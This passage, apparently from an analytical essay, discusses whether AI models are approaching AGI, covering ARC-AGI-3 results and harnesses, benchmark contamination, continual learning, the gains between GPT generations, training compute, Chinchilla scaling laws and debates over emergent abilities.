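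ARC Prize does have reason to be wary of harnesses. In its early tests, a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers' strategies had helped with one game without making the model better at games in general. Chollet, as quoted by Noqta, rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings open to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses under separate labels.

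### Scores since Astra

Several other models came close to Astra's score within three months.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4% | Not labelled |
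| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not labelled |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not labelled |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The later dates and scores come from ARC Prize's summary table, which does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter to reach 100%. The table's 99.95% for GPT-6 must also be a provider adapter result, while its score for GPT-5.6 comes from the standard harness. Since the table mixes results from both setups, the other models' scores of 96% to 99% may also depend on their developers' memory features.

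ARC-AGI-3 also measures only one kind of efficiency. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, so the games don't test whether a player would remember the lesson a week later. Their fixed rules and goals are another limit.

ARC Prize has also given conflicting accounts of whether the public or private games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes the public games as easier, but the foundation's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, fit the report better. Comparisons between public and private scores are therefore rough.

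### Could practice on similar puzzles explain the gains?

A model could score well on new puzzles without being good at learning if its developer had trained it on enough puzzles of the same kind. The developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions with a program, then train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle would resemble one from training.

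Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or by accident. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, its reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though they could not say how much this had raised its score.

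ARC-AGI-3 makes such preparation harder. Only 25 of its games are public, the private ones use largely different mechanics, and developers agree not to keep data from the tests. These measures protect the answers, but a company can still build thousands of its own grid games to train on. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump to 30%, and The Decoder considered targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes.

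The speed of the improvement fits that suspicion. The best score rose from 0.5% to nearly 100% in under six months, and models from three companies were above 97% by mid-November. Skill at the earlier puzzles had not transferred well. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 38.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, even with the better memory settings.

But training on similar games cannot account for all of it. Sol's score nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings, with no new training. Astra's notes also show it working out particular games, using a shorthand it invented to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. For example, "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms in a set order. Astra could well have picked up the habit of taking such notes from practice on other games, but the facts in them had to come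 from the game it was playing.

So practice on similar games probably explains part of the gains, and it more likely taught models a way to explore such games than a stock of answers. People also get better at new games by playing old ones, but they can use much the same approach to work out a new phone or a new job. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model can do that. Success on a kind of task that no developer had reason to prepare for would be better evidence.

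### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures whether models that do well on hard problems can also be relied on for easy ones. It shows whether models can still answer a question after small changes to it, though it does not test learning directly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote questions that seemed simple for people and that at least one leading model had got wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

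Kelly and colleagues gave every question six times to each of 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right, four times each. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, are all correct is:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

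Here C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *n*. Five correct answers out of six give 5/15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%. On this measure the top five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than chance to fail the others, which suggests that the models usually had the skill but applied it unreliably. About 8% of the wrong answers instead showed poor transfer of a very basic sort, in which the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail that had changed. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the examiners had altered its key condition.

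Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, often by one. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only three on vision questions.

Individual people answered the original questions in the final set correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' score on one try. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. If people's mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who understands one version of a question usually understands the others.

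People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the opposite. Across 19 types of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for the models (correlation −0.64). People answered a larger set of questions than the models did, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. A model's place on a scale of human ability therefore depends a great deal on which questions are on the test.

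Results on other vision tests are mixed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better than people at judging distances and positions in real photographs, answering 94.2% of relative-position questions correctly, compared with 87.2% for people. However, people beat the base models on simulated images.

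Weak perception may also have held down the early ARC-AGI-3 scores. ARC Prize rejected this explanation because a model with the right strategy could play some games well through the same interface. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning in these games. If so, some of the rise in scores reflects better reading of the grid rather than faster learning.

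### Continual learning

Continual learning means acquiring and keeping new skills and knowledge after release. One reason Altman gave for not calling GPT-5 AGI was that it can't do this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had made the argument more fully two months before GPT-5 launched, in his essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model may become quite good at a job during a long session, but it loses that understanding when the session ends.

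Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes instructions based on what went wrong, and the next student reads them and tries to play without ever having practised. However good the instructions became, no student would learn to play this way. Patel expected written summaries to work better in programming, where most of the job is already text, than in other kinds of work.

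The standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 is a little like that saxophone lesson, because at each turn the model has a record and some notes but none of its earlier thoughts. Astra still scored 62.7%, so good notes can convey more than the analogy suggests. But the rules of a puzzle game, unlike the feel of a saxophone reed, fit into a few lines of text.

The main reply to Patel is that a model may not need to change its weights to learn if it can keep good enough notes. Agno, a company that makes software for AI agents, tested this on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. It had GPT-5.6 play and write down what it learned, then gave the notes to Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model.

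| Player | Score | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with its own notes | 100 | 80,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash without notes | 37.3 | 195,000 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with GPT-5.6's notes | 96.4 | 65,000 |

People cannot pass on a skill nearly this quickly. But a manual for a game is close to an answer key, so the experiment tests how well one model can use another's discoveries and reveals little about how well a model makes its own. Agno also has a commercial interest in the result.

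Models differ in how much they gain from notes. Anthropic had two of its models play *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game, and gave them files for storing what they learned. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. It seems that using external memory well is a separate skill and that newer models are better at it.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. A model that writes down a false rule will go on following it, as a person might keep a bad habit. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tried to prevent this with an agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that revises its memory at regular intervals and whenever it loses a game or finishes a level. Each entry has a confidence rating from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule it has confirmed repeatedly.

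Test-time training is a more direct answer to Patel's objection because it changes the weights. NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest, used it with a four-billion-parameter model and scored 24% on the private puzzles. A year later, the winning score was 91.25%, and Faisal credits test-time adaptation and symbolic reasoning for the contestants' progress. But this training fits the network to the puzzle at hand. A continual learner would have to keep adding new skills for months without damaging the old ones.

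None of these experiments follows a model through weeks of real work to see whether it improves as a new employee would. Such an experiment would test Patel's argument much better than any puzzle game. For now, developers can add knowledge and skills by training and releasing new versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol 27 days after GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 another seven weeks later. But the company chooses what goes into that training, so a correction a customer makes on Monday is unlikely to change how the model does the job on Tuesday unless it is in the notes.

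## How much did each GPT generation improve on the last?

Models keep little of what they learn while in use, so nearly all their improvement comes from training between releases. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were clearly much better than their predecessors, largely because OpenAI used far more computing power to train them. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by a similar amount, but OpenAI had already released much of that gain in models with other names. GPT-6 Astra scores much higher than its predecessor on some tests and only slightly higher on others.

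Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. The figures for GPT-4 and later models are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | Main change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | About 10²¹ | More text and parameters than GPT-1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | About 3 × 10²³ | Same method, over 100 times the parameters |
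| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Images as well as text, and human feedback |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁶ | More pretraining |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Much more reinforcement learning |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Unpublished, but OpenAI's largest run | Over 100,000 chips, with other models helping to supervise |

The GPT-4 estimate comes from *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The GPT-2 figure follows from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs. GPT-3 therefore took roughly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 67 times as much as GPT-3. People in the field usually round both steps to a hundredfold.

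### GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI held back the largest version for nine months because it feared misuse. GPT-3 had much the same design but was far larger, and it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI measured GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In one test, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without following the earlier sentences. GPT-2 got 63% right, while GPT-3 got 76% with no examples and 86% with a few. Given examples of addition, GPT-3 got every two-digit sum right but only about a quarter of four-digit sums.

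OpenAI made modest claims about GPT-3. In July 2020 Altman wrote that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse" of what AI would do.

### GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3. By then OpenAI had learned to train models with human feedback, which made them much better at following instructions. Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022. OpenAI therefore already had it when ChatGPT launched that November on the weaker GPT-3.5.

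Test scores rose sharply from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 got 44% and GPT-4 got 86%. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. The legal scholar Eric Martínez later found that OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with a group that included many people who had failed the exam before. Against a more typical group, he put GPT-4 below the 69th percentile, still a large improvement on GPT-3.5.

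GPT-4 was also more useful than GPT-3.5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as good for little beyond a proof of concept, whereas Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into products. But Altman introduced GPT-4 as "still flawed, still limited".

Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, made the boldest claim, that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published it in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* on 22 March 2023, five days before Chen's post about GPT-5. They had spent months with an early, text-only version of the model.

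Bubeck and colleagues worried that GPT-4 had been trained on the standard benchmarks, so they invented their own problems. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book to support the laptop.

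These examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in ways its training text was unlikely to contain. They reveal less about how reliably it could do so, because the researchers picked the examples and outsiders couldn't rerun them on the same early version. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. They also listed what the model lacked, including planning, long-term memory and any way to keep learning, so their use of "AGI" required breadth but not humanlike learning.

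### The models between GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI made larger promises for GPT-5. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5*, an essay from the week of the launch, quotes the company calling the model "a significant step along the path to AGI". Altman compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert" in any topic.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists the models OpenAI released in between, including GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. The most important was o1, released in September 2024, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

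According to OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 30.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, while o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. About 38 of the 44 points gained between GPT-4o and GPT-5 had therefore come by the time o3 was released. GPT-5 was a small improvement for subscribers who already used o3, but people who had only used the free version got most of the gain at once. Wildeford made this point in the subtitle of *GPT-5*, "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people".

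GPT-4.5 was a test of the older method. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant it to become GPT-5. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* checks whether it performed as well as expected, using the scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate a rough relationship between pretraining compute and performance. GPT-4.5 did as well as that relationship predicts, or slightly better.

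This suggests that more pretraining still improved the models, although some of GPT-4.5's gain may have come from better training methods developed in the two years after GPT-4 rather than from the extra compute. The gain matched the trend but was not enough to sell the model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

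### Why GPT-5 used less compute

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift toward post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. When reasoning methods made post-training more productive, scaling it up took much less compute than scaling up pretraining.

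In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from $20 million of pretraining, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark. It also excludes spending on experiments, which had increased at OpenAI.

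OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, the training data and the compute for experiments while rivals were catching up. So the lower figure for GPT-5 reflects where extra spending helped most in 2025, and is weak evidence about whether larger models had stopped improving.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

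When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it made the model the only option in ChatGPT without notice, and the router that was supposed to choose the right version for each request failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. Some users therefore judged GPT-5 by answers from its weaker versions. OpenAI soon restored the older models for paying customers.

GPT-5 was also not clearly ahead of its rivals. Wildeford noted that it was about level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and did not beat xAI's Grok 4 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Sources disagree about the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *AISN 61 OpenAI releases GPT-5* credited GPT-5 with the best result, while the University of Edinburgh essay gave it 42% and Grok 4 44%. The 44% came from Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on each question, so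 the ranking depends on which versions are compared.

GPT-5 improved on earlier models, especially in using software tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that it scored 96.7% on a customer-service benchmark that requires many tool calls and was only two months old at the time. But this kind of progress is hard to see in a short chat.

Much of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from its name, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had led people to expect a large improvement with each new main number. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* reports expecting a jump as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and finding what seemed more like a product release. It also warns that a small improvement in one release does not mean that AI progress has stalled.

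*Slaughterhouse GPT-5* described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to incremental gains. The University of Edinburgh essay suggested that the router might be an admission that large language models could not improve much further.

### Was there a plateau?

To test the impression that progress had slowed, Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, and GPT-4 with GPT-3. Few benchmarks can cover all three models, because those on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score were nearly saturated by 2025. Epoch AI instead chose tests that were prominent in each period, and found dramatic gains in both. This method favours large gains in both comparisons, since it picks tests that the older model did badly on.

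A better comparison uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the time horizon at about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. It increased 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

The second increase was smaller, but it also took less time, so the pace did not slow. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, and a 36-fold increase is a little over five doublings, or one every six and a half months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and a 25-fold increase is one doubling about every six months. However, METR's tasks are mostly software work, where progress was faster than in many other areas.

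Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared around the same time, and critics declared a plateau more than a year later.

GPT-5 scored 9.9% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% eleven months later. OpenAI reports that Astra then helped improve a mathematical result about gaps between primes. For more than a decade, the best general result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and the work Astra contributed to lowered it to 186.

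The critics were right that OpenAI had stopped getting its largest improvements from pretraining alone and was releasing improvements in smaller steps.

### GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept updating its models after GPT-5. 9to5Mac lists updates from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 in July 2026, with improvements in professional work, computer use and working independently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) called even that update "a next-generation model".

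In the spring, Brockman told Big Technology (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". When Astra came out on 3 September, he called it a "generational leap", according to Fried. Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models did much of the training supervision.

OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size or architecture. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained it on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of that speed, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 40 times the training compute of GPT-4 and four times that of GPT-4.5. The 100 days and the 40% are guesses, so the true total could easily be half or double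 that.

Even twice as much compute would be far below the old pattern of 100-fold increases, which can no longer continue with each new main version number. Two such increases after GPT-4 would have put GPT-6 at about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that a national project on the scale of the Apollo programme, spending $244 billion a year for three years, could pay for a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

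Pretraining seems to have mattered again. According to Franzen, Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, said that tests during pretraining pointed to a larger gain from Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. OpenAI has not published those tests. The best public evidence is its launch page, which compares Astra with Sol and rival models on dozens of benchmarks. The six benchmarks below show how much the results vary.

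FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Terminal-Bench Science consists of scientific tasks that a model carries out through typed commands. AutomationBench covers office workflows across several applications, and DeepSWE covers software engineering. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain | Best rival listed |
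|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 95.3% |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 73.8% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 0.3 | 65.7 |

The table covers only the last eight weeks of a 13-month generation, because GPT-5.6 was itself an update from July 2026. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra is much larger on some tests. GPT-5 scored about 86% on GPQA Diamond, ten points below Astra, and nine of those points came from the updates up to GPT-5.6. On ARC-AGI-2, Astra scored 85 points higher than GPT-5, and about 83 of those points came from the updates.

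### Why points near a ceiling mislead

A model that already gets 94.6% cannot gain more than 5.4 points, however much it improves. A fairer measure for percentages is the change in log-odds. If *p* is the share of answers a model gets right, its log-odds are:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of right answers for each wrong one. For three rows of the table, the change from Sol to Astra is:

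- FrontierMath Tier 4: ln(0.976 / 0.024) − ln(0.830 / 0.170) ≈ 3.7 − 1.6 = 2.1
- Terminal-Bench Science: ln(0.646 / 0.354) − ln(0.224 / 0.776) ≈ 0.6 − (−1.2) = 1.8
- GPQA Diamond: ln(0.960 / 0.040) − ln(0.946 / 0.054) ≈ 3.2 − 2.9 = 0.3

The gain on Terminal-Bench Science is almost three times the gain on FrontierMath in points. In log-odds, the FrontierMath gain is slightly larger, because Sol got about five problems right for each one it got wrong and Astra got about 41. GPQA Diamond and DeepSWE scores both rose by 1.4 points, but Astra made about a quarter fewer mistakes than Sol on GPQA and only about 5% fewer on DeepSWE, where the log-odds change was 0.07.

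Log-odds are less reliable near 100%, where a few questions can change them a lot. The FrontierMath scores all fit a set of 41 problems to within a tenth of a point. If the set has 41 problems, Astra missed one, and missing two would have made the change 1.4 instead of 2.1. On GPQA Diamond, the whole gain is about three of 198 questions. Any error in the answer key would also lower a perfect model's score, so both models may already be close to the real maximum.

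Saturation also makes follow-up models hard to judge. GPT-6.2 came out in November and beat Astra by less than a point on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Scores on both tests are too close to the maximum to show whether GPT-6.2 is a small improvement or a large one.

### How firm are the Astra scores?

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that some of the numbers changed within hours. Sol's FrontierMath score went from 83% to 80.5% and back. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, rose to 83%, and is now listed as 87.8% again. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test briefly fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%.

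OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version, software and run. That explanation is reasonable, but it also makes a 1.4-point gain weak evidence of improvement. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort. Picking the best of several noisy results raises scores slightly, even if OpenAI conducts every run honestly.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that tests AI models, got the opposite result on DeepSWE. Astra scored 68% when run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, below Sol's 72%. Astra's rating was also about 45 Elo points lower than Sol's on the professional tasks of GDPval-AA, which on the usual scale means that Sol would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped working too early.

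The near tie on the Intelligence Index did not last either. Artificial Analysis revised the index the day after the launch, dropping GPQA Diamond as saturated and adding harder office tasks, and Astra's lead grew from 0.3 points to four. After another revision five days later, Astra scored 53 and Sol 47, though neither model had changed since the launch.

A new test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, accounts for 1.9 points of that six-point gap, since Astra leads Sol on it by 19.2 points and it makes up 10% of the revised index. Harder tests are better at telling strong models apart, but the choice of tests also affects which strengths count toward the score. On the evidence so far, Astra is a large advance in mathematics and in operating computers, and a small or doubtful one in ordinary software engineering.

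### What rivals did between releases

Looking only at GPT models makes progress seem more abrupt than it was. On MMLU, GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by 42 points. But DeepMind's Gopher had reached 60% in December 2021, its Chinchilla reached 68% the following March, and Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75% in October 2022. GPT-4 beat Flan-PaLM by 11 points.

Astra's biggest gains also shrink when it is compared with the best available model instead of Sol. On Terminal-Bench Science, Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July, scored 30.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 52.6% by the time Astra launched. Astra scored 42 points higher than Sol but only 12 points higher than the best available model. On AutomationBench, it led Sol by 23 points and the best available model by ten. The best score on Terminal-Bench Science still nearly tripled in eight weeks, but models from more than one company contributed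 to that increase.

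## Does AI capability grow smoothly or in jumps?

If capability jumps, the next GPT could reach AGI even though its predecessor was far from it. There is evidence for both smooth growth and jumps. A language model's average error in predicting text falls very smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Broad measures of capability have risen fairly steadily for years, with at least one lasting change of pace, in 2024.

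### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error, called the loss, to the model's size, training data and computing power. The loss is the penalty −log *p*, which pretraining lowers, averaged over many tokens.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their losses. It usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions:

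L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.
- *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- *A* and *B* set the size of those two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink.

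The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. If a developer uses ten times the parameters and ten times the data, training compute, which is roughly 6*ND*, rises about 100-fold. The size term falls to about 46% of its old value (10^−0.34) and the data term to about 52% (10^−0.28), while *E* stays the same.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives such a model a loss of 1.94, of which the two reducible terms make up only 0.25. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would take 100 times the compute and lower the loss by 6%, to 1.81. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens would rise from about 14% to 16%.

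Compute increases of about that size separated GPT-2 from GPT-3 and GPT-3 from GPT-4, so small changes in loss evidently go with large changes in what a model can do.

The exact numbers are less certain than the smooth shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that this happened because its own fitting software had stopped too early. With the corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, the tenfold increases would shrink the two terms to about 45% and 43%.

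Developers also don't always follow the formula, which finds the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), some deliberately train a small model on far more data than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Emergent abilities

Scores on particular tasks may jump even while the loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply. They collected dozens of examples from several companies' models.

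| Ability | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters |
| Benefit from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
| Above-chance answers on MMLU's 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion |
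| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion |

The last row shows how such an ability can mislead a forecaster. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test, Word in Context. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was at fault and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with broadly the same design and about eight times the compute.

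Better data or training methods can lower the thresholds at which abilities appear. In one experiment, training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different architecture.

On six of the tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the models' loss on the correct answers as well as their accuracy. The loss improved even among small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, so those models were getting closer to the right answers in a way that accuracy didn't measure.

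### The choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of the sudden jumps to the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is *p*¹⁰.

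| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the share of correct answers goes from almost nothing to 90%. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with 0.5 accuracy per token gets one answer in a thousand right, so on a test of 100 questions it will usually score zero and seem to lack the ability altogether. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.)

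They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-answer accuracy jumped as the models grew. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, the improvement was gradual. More test questions showed that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right.

They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in it appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them on an all-or-nothing basis.

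### All-or-nothing tasks

The metric critique explains how smooth progress can produce a jump in scores, but the jump may still matter to users. For example, a bank cannot use a transfer with one wrong digit in the account number. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related argument that a score's meaning for task mastery matters, not only its mathematical form.

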